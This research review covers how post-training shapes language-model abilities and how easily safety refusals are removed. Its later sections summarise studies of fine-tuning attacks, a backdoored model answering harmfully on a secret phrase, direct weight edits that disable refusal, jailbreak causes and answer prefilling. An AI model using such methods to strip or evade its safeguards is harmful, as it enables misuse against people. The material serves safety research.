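They also measured how much tuning had changed the model's choice of tokens. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B write answers and checked how highly the base model ranked the chat model's token at each position. That token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens whose ranking differed most were mostly greetings, transitions and safety wording such as "sorry" and "cannot", and the differences were smaller later in the answer.

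Those percentages make tuning look smaller than it is. At each position, the base model predicted the next token from text the chat model had already written, which makes their choices more likely to match. A few tokens can also determine the rest of an answer, as when the first one is "sorry".

### Scores instead of preferences

LIMA's evidence was also thin because it came mainly from preferences between answers to open-ended prompts, and people may prefer an answer for its style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. On a maths test, the LIMA-trained model got 14.7% right and the maths-trained model got 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's own instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answer 84.4%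 of the time and the maths-trained model's 0.24% of the time. On questions that require several steps of factual reasoning, though, GPT-4o's preferences agreed with the accuracy scores.

Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of training examples, up to 10,000, for maths, coding, multi-step questions and instruction following. Across the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, performance $P$ grew roughly as a power law in the number of examples $D$:

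$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

The constant $b$ depends on the model and the task. If $b$ were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 1.78, for example from 20% to about 36%. The law can't hold indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the curves showed no sign that 1,000 examples were enough.

They sorted the mistakes by type and found that formatting errors mostly levelled off after 100 examples, as Zhou and colleagues would have predicted, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples increased. They also found that a model trained on multi-step questions was better than its base model at learning and using facts from news stories published after its pretraining. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

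However, a rising curve doesn't clearly refute the view that later training brings out existing abilities, because more examples might give a model a new ability or make it use an old one more reliably. The two sides also had no definition of "ability" or "knowledge".

### The length of the missing program

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, supplies a definition that avoids both words. Take a task $T$, such as school maths problems, and a target score $\delta$, such as 90% correct. The *task complexity* is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target:

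$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

From scratch, that program would presumably be enormous, because it would have to contain a command of English and a way to plan a calculation. The *conditional* task complexity is the same quantity when the program can also use a model's weights, $\theta$, free of charge:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

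The difference between a task's complexity without the model and with it is the amount of information the model contains about the task. The hypothesis then becomes that many tasks with high complexity have low complexity once a pretrained model is available.

No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built the shortest they could, which gives an upper bound on the minimum length. Some programs added a compressed prompt to the model's input, some contained a few compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before use, and others contained a small set of extra weights. These correspond to three older arguments for the hypothesis (prompting works, a few examples work, changing a few weights works), and the new measure puts them on one scale. Prompts gave the best results for the shortest programs, training examples for medium-length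 ones and extra weights for the longest.

The experiments used SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and the two sizes of Olmo 3, all from the end of the first pretraining stage. The tasks were school maths, translation from English to French, and following checkable rules such as "do not use commas". On their own, the three models got between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems right. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the larger Olmo model's score to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph from a standard image collection, raised it to 78.4%. For translation, a 499-byte program raised the smaller Olmo model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures similarity to a human translation.

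Both sides of the argument can be right about these numbers, because whether adaptation counts as superficial depends on the score required. Half a kilobyte is enough for a good maths score, as Zhou and colleagues would expect. But programs much larger than 151 kilobytes hardly improved on 78.4%, so the last part of the range may need far more information. Raghavendra and colleagues saw performance still rising in that part.

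Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models before and after post-training. Pretraining made high scores possible at all. The best maths score they could get from the smaller Olmo design was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% with pretrained ones. Reaching the top of a pretrained model's range could take a long program, though:

| Model and task | Program needed before post-training |
|---|---|
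| Olmo 3 7B, school maths | 0.6 megabytes |
| Olmo 3 7B, checkable rules | 3.1 megabytes |
| SmolLM3, school maths | 6.2 gigabytes |

The last figure is about the size of all SmolLM3's weights, so the program was in effect a whole new model. After post-training, enlarging the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference, because the weights now held information that the program would otherwise have had to supply. Some of this came from practice, as the post-training data for both models included material for these same maths and rule-following tests. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best maths score from 58.4% to 82.8%.

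The definition doesn't specify what counts as "superficial". Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled threshold for how short a program must be or how high it must score, so they reported the whole trade-off between length and score. They also had no way to estimate how long a program would be without any model, so the claim that these tasks are complex to begin with remains an assumption, though a safe one. Finally, the measure counts only the finished program and leaves out the data and computing time used to find it, which matter a good deal to how hard something is in practice.

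### What reinforcement learning adds

The argument intensified again in 2025 over reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the training stage many researchers credited with teaching models to reason. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base and trained models on *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

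An invented example shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, and after reinforcement learning it always solves 40 of them and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 40 and the base model about 1. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model still solves 40, but the base model solves about 92.

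Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in maths, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but gives it no new ones.

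They didn't extend this to all post-training. A model trained on the written-out reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a much stronger model, clearly beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. They suggested that reinforcement learning might do the same with longer training, better exploration or practice in interactive environments.

One objection is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer. Answers in AIME, a US school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on about 64% of problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, and by that measure the trained models stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had anticipated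 the problem and read the reasoning for the hardest solved problems. In one set of 25, the base model had solved at least 24 with valid reasoning. That is good evidence against pure luck, but it covers few problems, and checking thousands of solutions by hand isn't practical.

Other researchers looked for abilities that a model could not have had before. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught models separate operations but withheld the combinations, and reported that the models learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. By contrast, *OMEGA* (2025) found that in most of its maths tests, models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed at problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero where a problem called for a new strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning enabled a model to progress from two-part problems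 to chains of three to five parts, but only if the model had already seen some two-part examples.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tries to reconcile these results by proposing that the answer depends on what the base model can already do. In Qu's experiment, three small models learned to rotate the digits of a five-digit string by one place and to add three to its first digit, each almost perfectly. Yet none solved any held-out problem that combined the two operations, even with 64 attempts.

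After reinforcement learning, two of the three models still solved none of the problems on a single attempt, while the third, Gemma 3 1B, went from zero to 48%. According to its training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before the reinforcement learning began, so it occasionally earned a reward. The other two apparently never earned one, so they had nothing to learn from.

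Qu also gave the models some worked combinations before reinforcement learning. After 100 of these, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems Qwen3 1.7B solved from 6% to 45% on a single attempt, and from 18% to 48% within 64 attempts. The gain within 64 attempts means the model was solving problems it had practically never solved before. After 300 worked combinations, the model could already solve most of the problems, and reinforcement learning mainly made it more reliable. These are toy tasks and very small models, but the pattern fits a result from *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), where midtraining followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on hard, unfamiliar problems than reinforcement learning alone with the same compute.

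For ordinary maths training, evidence from autumn 2026 mostly favours Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The study found that short training mostly improved formatting, while longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

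Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined which parts of a model's answers accounted for its improvement after reinforcement learning. The training had raised a 4-billion-weight Qwen model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write, and substituted the trained model's preferred token only where the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% on its own. But fixed rules for inserting "Wait", a word the trained model often uses before checking its work, made the base model worse. The trained model had learned where to change course, which was harder to imitate than the words it used.

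With 256 attempts per problem, the base and trained models both scored about 61%, while a mixture of the two scored 67.5%. The trained model's choices were therefore still useful even when it no longer outperformed the base model. Its weakness at that point was a lack of variety, since 16 of its answers to a problem had only about three different openings, compared with nearly 16 for the base model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a related explanation for the losses on hard problems, which is that training can settle on a common wrong approach before it has sampled the rare correct one.

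Several other results from 2026 point towards new abilities, but most come from tests that allowed only a few attempts. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for and use information, and the trained model did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to unfinished base models and improved their results at both one and 32 attempts, but Yue and colleagues often saw base models overtake trained ones only beyond 32 attempts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a different training objective and produced solutions to which the base model assigned very low probability, though for only three problems. The clearest case comes from *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, which used a small model whose pretraining data was fully known. The model learned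 to solve problems that it had rarely solved before this training, even with many more attempts.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as adding an ability. Qu points out that no finite number of attempts is enough to distinguish a solution with zero probability from a very rare one. A solution that turns up once in 100,000 attempts is useless, so training that makes it dependable has, for practical purposes, added an ability. Most of these studies used small open-weight models and fairly short training, so they provide little evidence about what the largest developers get from much longer runs.

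### Abilities and refusals

All of this is about what a model can do, while safety training mostly affects what it will do. Knowing where a model's abilities come from therefore doesn't settle how easily its refusals can be removed. Reinforcement learning could create new abilities and still add refusals that are easy to remove. Refusals could also be hard to remove even if every ability came from pretraining. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write of "adapting" models rather than "aligning" them to keep their claim separate from claims about safety.

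Refusals may take little training to add, since a base model can already write them and its internal activations differ between harmful and harmless requests. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples showed the assistant fully or partly declining a request. After training, the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. The few examples taught it to refuse without teaching it to recognise every request it should refuse.

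If the harmful knowledge dates from pretraining and refusals only make the model less ready to use it, a little further training may well be enough to bring it back. That makes cheap removal plausible, but it doesn't follow from the results on task complexity. Those results say that a short program can draw good performance out of the base weights $\theta$. Someone who wants to undo safety training starts from different weights, $\theta'$. One sure way to proceed is to recover the base weights and then run the short program, which gives a bound, leaving out a small constant:

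$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta') \le C(T_\delta \mid \theta) + K(\theta \mid \theta')$$

Here $K(\theta \mid \theta')$ is the length of the shortest program that turns the safety-trained weights back into the base weights. Safety training may have changed billions of numbers, and a record of all those changes could take up gigabytes. A much shorter program might remove the safety behaviour while leaving most of the changes in place, but the bound doesn't guarantee that one exists. Even if it does, finding it could take a lot of data and computing time. If the developer also publishes the base model, as the Olmo team does, nobody needs to undo the safety training, because the base weights never had all of it.

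The tasks used to produce the kilobyte figures were also harmless. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using the same measure to judge the release of open-weight models. If access to the weights hardly shortens the program needed for a harmful task, releasing them has not made that task much easier.

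## How little further training weakens or removes safety behaviour?

The results on task complexity left open whether a small amount of further training could make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. Experiments since 2023 have found that very little can be enough. They use *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model on a small dataset, often by someone other than its developer. Businesses routinely fine-tune models for particular jobs, and this often weakens refusals, though few businesses intend it to.

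### Ten examples

In the founding study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI's customers could fine-tune by uploading data, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the harmful-response rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

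Fine-tuning on ten harmful requests with harmful answers raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, and OpenAI charged less than $0.20 for it. Ten examples raised Llama's rate from 0.3% to 50.0% in five training steps, and a hundred raised it to 80.0%. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the models had generalised from a few examples to many other requests they would normally refuse. For comparison, the Olmo team used about 90,000 safety prompts in instruction tuning alone.

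The rate counts only answers with the top score of 5, so it leaves out partly harmful ones. After training on ten examples, Llama's average score was 3.58. Half its answers scored 5, so the other half must have averaged 2.16. Since none of that other half scored above 4, at least 38% of them scored above the minimum of 1. This means at least another 19% of all answers were harmful to some degree.

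Fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour even when the training data contains nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues wrote ten harmless conversations that trained the model to put obedience first. Training on these raised the harmfulness rate to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama, and none of the moderation tools the team tried flagged them. Since LIMA learned to decline many sensitive requests from 13 examples, it is perhaps not so surprising that ten can have the opposite effect.

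Microsoft reported in February 2026 that training on a single prompt weakened the safety behaviour of all 15 open-weight models it tested.

### Harmless data

Qi and colleagues also tested *benign fine-tuning*, in which the data has no harmful content and nobody intends to weaken safety. One pass over Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday instructions and answers, raised the harmful-response rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly, a similar dataset, raised the rates to 23.9% and 12.1%. Both models' refusals weakened more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for requests in other categories.

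The effect has since appeared in newer models. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model and a 7-billion-weight Mistral model on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets. They repeated each run five times with different random seeds, which set the order of the data and other chance elements of training. Including a control experiment, they had 150 versions to test. Average harmfulness rose substantially for both models on both datasets.

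In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of data. They fine-tuned four models on up to five harmless datasets each and averaged refusal rates over seven sets of harmful requests. Fifteen of the 16 resulting models refused less often than before. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
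|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

Training on maths data did little damage, while training on general instructions did a lot to every model. The effect of general instructions makes some sense, since those datasets consist of examples in which the assistant does whatever it is asked. But the code results are hard to explain this way. The same code data left Qwen's refusals almost intact and nearly wiped out those of the smaller Llama. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences mean little, but a gap of 64 points is unlikely to be chance.

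Commercial data can have the same effect. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuning models of up to 8 billion weights on 5,000 real messages from a booking-support service cut the average share of strong refusals to harmful requests from 42.6% to single digits. The results were worst when the messages still contained customers' personal details. Seth and colleagues trained a small Llama on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and its refusal rate on one standard test fell from 87.0% to 57.5%.

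Other average increases are much smaller. In *SafeGene* (2026), which covered five model families and four tasks, fine-tuning raised the mean harmful-response rate from 32.2% to 39.9%. Those models already answered nearly a third of the harmful requests before fine-tuning, so they had less safety to lose.

### Why some harmless data does more damage

Fraser and colleagues tested whether the damage comes from the training process or from what the data contains. They trained the small Llama model on the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, but replaced the original answers with ones the model had written. Harmfulness rose far less than with the original answers, and after one pass over the Dolly questions the model was slightly safer than before this training.

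The loss formula may explain this. A model gives high probability to text it would have written anyway, so its loss on that text is low and training changes the weights little. Answers in an unfamiliar style produce a higher loss and larger weight changes, some of which affect refusals.

Harmless examples also differ greatly in how much they weaken safety behaviour. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by He and colleagues, who looked for harmless examples that would change a model's weights in much the same direction as harmful ones. Training on 100 of these raised the harmful-response rate to over 70%, while training on 100 random examples from the same data raised it to 13%.

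Removing the worst examples would not necessarily solve the problem. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) compared the harmless examples that conflicted most with safety training and those that conflicted least. In one comparison, switching to the second group lowered the harmful-response rate from 83.0% to 54.2%. But the rate stayed above 52% under every version of safety training the researchers tried.

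In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked instead at the original safety data. They hypothesised that refusals break more easily when the safety training examples resemble the later fine-tuning data. Companies rarely publish their safety data, so the team built its own assistants from a Llama 2 base model with 7 billion weights. It trained them all to follow instructions on the same 52,000 conversations, and drew the safety examples from 7,774 harmful prompts with answers from Meta's own chat model.

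To measure similarity, they ran each example through a model and recorded its internal state at the last token, which is a long list of numbers. They compared two such lists $a$ and $b$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

This is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each fine-tuning dataset, the team picked the 5,000 safety examples most similar to it, the 5,000 least similar and 5,000 at random. The table gives the harmful-response rates of the resulting models.

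| Later fine-tuning | No safety data | 5,000 most similar | 5,000 random | 5,000 least similar | All safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 7.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Alpaca | 55.3% | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 32.3% |
| Summaries of chats | 55.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% | 29.7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 75.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% | 64.0% |

The results for the two harmless datasets fit the hypothesis, but the differences are only 5 and 3.3 points. Nearly all the scores are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which implies a test of 300 requests, so chance alone would typically move each score by almost 3 points. The results for the harmful examples contradict the hypothesis, since the least similar safety data gave the worst result. Hsiung and colleagues found a larger difference in a 13-billion-weight model trained on chat summaries, where the rate was 80.3%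 with the most similar safety data and 70.0% with the least. Similarity probably matters somewhat, but the amount of safety data mattered more in the 7-billion-weight model, since using all of it beat every selection of 5,000 on every dataset.

The first column gives the rate for a model that never had any safety training. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, that model had a rate of 55.3%, while the model trained with all the safety data went from 3.3% to 32.3%. The harmless Alpaca data therefore removed a little over half of the protection. The 100 harmful examples removed about 84% of it. Deliberate attacks of this kind thus remove most of the safety behaviour, while ordinary fine-tuning weakens it.

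### Measurement problems

Some of the measured harm may come from broken answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 harmful requests. One dataset consisted of multiple-choice science questions answered with a single letter, and models trained on it sometimes answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard, the Meta classifier that judged the answers, labelled many of these letters unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone do harm.

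On that dataset, the measured rate rose from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen3 8B and from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen3 4B. Much of both increases probably comes from this mistake. The team recommends checking how coherent a model's answers are before trusting its safety score, a check that earlier studies often skipped.

The same experiments also include cases where benign fine-tuning did no harm. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers 5.1% of the time before fine-tuning and between 3.6% and 7.8% after training on the four datasets with checkable answers. Training on school maths reduced Qwen3 4B's rate from 27.0% to 8.5%, yet Seth and colleagues found that this model refused slightly less after maths training. Both results can be right because Seth and colleagues measured refusals rather than unsafe answers, and some answers are neither.

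The same distinction may help explain why two studies disagree about longer training. Fraser and colleagues, who counted requests that the model fulfilled, found that harmfulness stayed high or kept rising over five passes through the data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who mainly counted unsafe content, found that harmfulness usually rose in the first one or two passes and then fell. When Vishnubhotla's team applied both measures to a 1-billion-weight Llama trained on Alpaca, harmful content became less common with more passes while compliance became more common overall.

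The choice of test requests can also reverse the conclusion about whether further training made a model safer. After training on school maths, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on one set of requests and less safe on another. Seth and colleagues' medical version of the same model refused 79.5% of harmful requests on one standard test and 22.1% on another. In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found large changes in measured safety. Models frequently improved on some tests and got worse on others.

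Two papers give conflicting evidence on whether medical training made UltraMedical models less safe. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the rate of unsafe responses to high-risk medical questions was 1.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 61.2% for UltraMedical, a medical version of it. Another medical version had a rate of only 4.8%. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found UltraMedical models consistently safer than the models they were built from, while three other medical families were less safe.

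The effect of further training also depends on the languages used for training and testing. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuning on harmless data translated into nine languages raised compliance with harmful requests as much as fourfold in some combinations of training and test language, so testing only in English could miss the increase.

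Results vary by chance even when the test stays the same. Fraser and colleagues trained a small Llama model on Dolly five times, changing only the random seed. After four passes, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. A researcher who trains one model with a proposed safeguard and one without it could easily mistake a difference caused by the seed for an effect of the safeguard.

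A low harmful-response rate can also be misleading if someone has deliberately tampered with the model. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a harmful-response rate of 4.2% on ordinary requests but 63.3% on requests containing a secret phrase, so a buyer who didn't know the phrase would probably have seen only the lower rate.

These problems cast much more doubt on the results for benign fine-tuning than on those for deliberate removal, where judging errors could not plausibly explain a rise from 1.8% to 88.8%. Most studies find that benign fine-tuning lowers safety on average, but the loss for a particular model and dataset is almost impossible to predict without testing.

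### What happens to the model's abilities

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals while leaving its competence largely intact, which makes the loss of refusals more serious. In Seth and colleagues' medical assistant, the refusal rate fell by 29.5 points, while the score on a medical exam fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%.

Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, studied deliberate removal in six models with between 4 and 14 billion weights. Three were ordinary assistants and three were reasoning models. Halloran compared fine-tuning on a mixture of harmless and harmful text with a direct edit to the weights that needs no further training. The edit blocks the internal signal that governs refusal. Both methods substantially lowered refusal rates in most of the models, and each was the more effective of the two in three of them.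 Their side effects were very different:

| Average change across six models | Fine-tuning | Direct edit |
|---|---|---|
| General ability and instruction following | −13.4% | −2.2% |
| False answers to factual questions | +8.9 points | +3.6 points |
| Summaries with factual errors | +41.2 points | −1.7 points |

The gap could be large. Llama 3.1 8B's score for following precise instructions fell from 79.9 to 30.9 after fine-tuning but was 80.3 after the direct edit, even though the edited model refused less often. A model can therefore lose refusals without losing much ability.

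The damage from fine-tuning might come entirely from the harmless text in the training mixture rather than from the loss of refusals. About 98% of the mixture was harmless text unrelated to following instructions, and enough of that could make any assistant perform worse. Halloran didn't report a comparison with models trained only on the harmless part.

A model that no longer refuses harmful requests may still be poor at carrying them out. In three of the six models, fine-tuning reduced refusals of harmful requests but also reduced, slightly or substantially, how often the model gave useful help with simulated cyberattacks. Harmful-response rates can therefore overstate the danger.

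### Larger and newer models

Larger models do not seem reliably harder to change. According to Fraser and colleagues, earlier researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights and cut their refusals of unsafe instructions from 100% to about 1%. They also cite a study in which fine-tuning on 340 examples removed GPT-4's safeguards. Halloran describes a similar result for GPT-4o, whose refusals on standard tests fell by as much as 95.8% after fine-tuning.

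There is less evidence on how model size affects the loss of safety in benign fine-tuning. When Hsiung and colleagues used all their safety data and then trained on chat summaries, their 13-billion-weight model went from 9.0% to 53.3%, compared with 29.7% for the smaller one. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tested medical versions of two Qwen3 models in Japanese conversations. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 at 8 billion weights and from 6.40 to 4.85 at 32 billion. The larger model's score fell more but started higher and stayed higher. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Llama, where harmfulness rose on average in the 1-billion-weight model but ended near its starting point in the 8-billion-weight one.

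Reasoning before answering did not protect models much either. Halloran's three reasoning models refused 39% to 81% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 22% to 35% afterwards. The ordinary assistants refused 81% to 99% before and 25% to 51% afterwards.

None of these studies fine-tuned the leading closed models of 2026. The largest open-weight model whose size they report has 70 billion weights and dates from 2023, and most of the recent work used models with 1 to 14 billion. Many of the experiments also trained only a small set of added weights, a method called low-rank adaptation that needs less computation, so they are weaker evidence about retraining a whole model. Seth and colleagues did not test long conversations or repeated rounds of fine-tuning, which are both common in real use. None of the studies compared how well training in plain refusals and training in safe completions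 survive fine-tuning in otherwise identical models.

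## Why can safety behaviour be bypassed without changing the model?

Fine-tuning removes refusals by changing a model's weights. People can also get harmful answers without changing the weights, by changing the text the model reads before or during its answer. Researchers call this a *jailbreak*. The safety training is still in the weights, so when a jailbreak succeeds, something about the text must keep that training from taking effect.

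### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes that later papers still build on. The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train an assistant to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. Usually one answer satisfies all three aims, but a request can set them against each other, for example by adding harmless-looking instructions that leave little room for a refusal. Refusing then goes against the training to follow instructions, and complying goes against the safety training.

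Part of the conflict comes from the training objective. With a KL penalty like InstructGPT's, a developer who teaches refusals has to trade safety against keeping the model close to its earlier training. The same trade-off applies to a bigger model trained on the same objective.

The second cause is *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model learns languages, formats and types of task in which it has seen few or no refusals. It may understand a harmful request in one of these forms and answer it.

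Wei and colleagues tested 30 ways of presenting a request, including unaltered controls, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, then among the strongest models. They used 32 harmful requests based on the two companies' safety testing and labelled the answers by hand. When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude none. But each model answered every request under at least one rewording. On another 317 requests, at least one of the three most effective rewordings got an answer from GPT-4 96% of the time and from Claude 99% of the time. Any on-topic answer counted, even if inaccurate, so these figures measure how often the models failed to refuse, not how dangerous their answers were.

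To test the role of competing objectives, the researchers altered two of the rewordings so that the added instructions no longer conflicted with refusing. One rewording's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%, and the other's fell from 25% to zero, which is fairly direct evidence for this cause. The evidence for mismatched generalisation is more circumstantial, because outsiders couldn't see what the safety training had covered. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, couldn't understand some unusual formats, so harmful requests in those formats failed. GPT-4 understood them and sometimes complied, so its greater ability made it vulnerable in a way that GPT-3.5 Turbo wasn't.

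Training against particular jailbreaks didn't solve the problem either. Claude refused every role-play request in the test, even a harmless one, which suggests that Anthropic had trained it to refuse them. Other rewordings still worked. The paper argues for *safety-capability parity*, the principle that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This includes filters outside the model, which can't screen text they are unable to interpret.

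It is less certain how well the two causes explain particular jailbreaks. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and adds that researchers still don't understand well why safeguards fail against some jailbreaks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) keeps both causes and attributes the second to overfitting, in which the model fits the patterns in limited safety training data too closely.

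*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) suggests how such overfitting could happen in reasoning models. If most training requests containing a word such as "exploit" end in a refusal, a model can predict the right output from the word alone. Once it has learned this shortcut, its loss is low, and little training signal remains for the harder task of judging what the user intends. The paper supports this with a heuristic analysis of a simplified model, so the mechanism is plausible rather than established. It would explain why the same model can refuse a harmless question about software flaws and answer a harmful one phrased in unfamiliar words.

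### Safety a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. They call this *shallow safety alignment*.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" tested the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, each with about 7 billion weights, on 330 harmful requests. Llama began 96.1% of its answers with one of two stock phrases, and Gemma began 96.7% with a single phrase. The base models, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests for Llama and 85.4% for Gemma. Making their answers start with a refusal phrase cut these rates to 2.1% and 1.0% with the best of five phrases, and to 16.4% and 14.1% with the worst. Pretraining had already taught the models how a refusal continues, so safety training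 could make them look safe just by making a refusal's opening words more likely.

Qi and colleagues used a tampered version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate harmful answers. At each position in these answers, they compared the next-token probabilities of a safety-trained model and its base model. The two models' predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later on, as measured by KL divergence. The comparison reflects all of post-training, including the parts unrelated to safety, but it shows that further into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicted text much as its base model did.

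The consequences are easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose a model starts its answer to a harmful request with a compliant opening once in 1,000 attempts, and that after such an opening it completes the harmful answer 90% of the time. The chance of a harmful answer is

$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(\text{opening}) \times P(\text{continuation} \mid \text{opening}) = 0.001 \times 0.9 = 0.0009$$

A test with 330 such requests and one answer to each would have a 74% chance of finding no harmful answers. But safety training has not restrained what follows the opening, so anyone who can supply the opening gets a harmful answer 90% of the time. Even without supplying it, someone who samples 1,000 answers to one request has a 59% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If safety training had instead cut the probability of a harmful continuation to 1%, supplying the opening would achieve very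 little.

The real models behaved much like this. Llama 2's chat version had a harmful-response rate near zero on plain requests. When its answer was made to begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the rate was 42.1%, and with 40 tokens it was 57.0%. People who run an open-weight model can control the start of its answers, and some commercial services have allowed this too. Other jailbreaks work less directly, by wording the request so that a compliant opening becomes likely. Competing objectives can have a similar effect, because an instruction that rules out the usual refusal phrases removes the part of the answer where most of the safety training acts.

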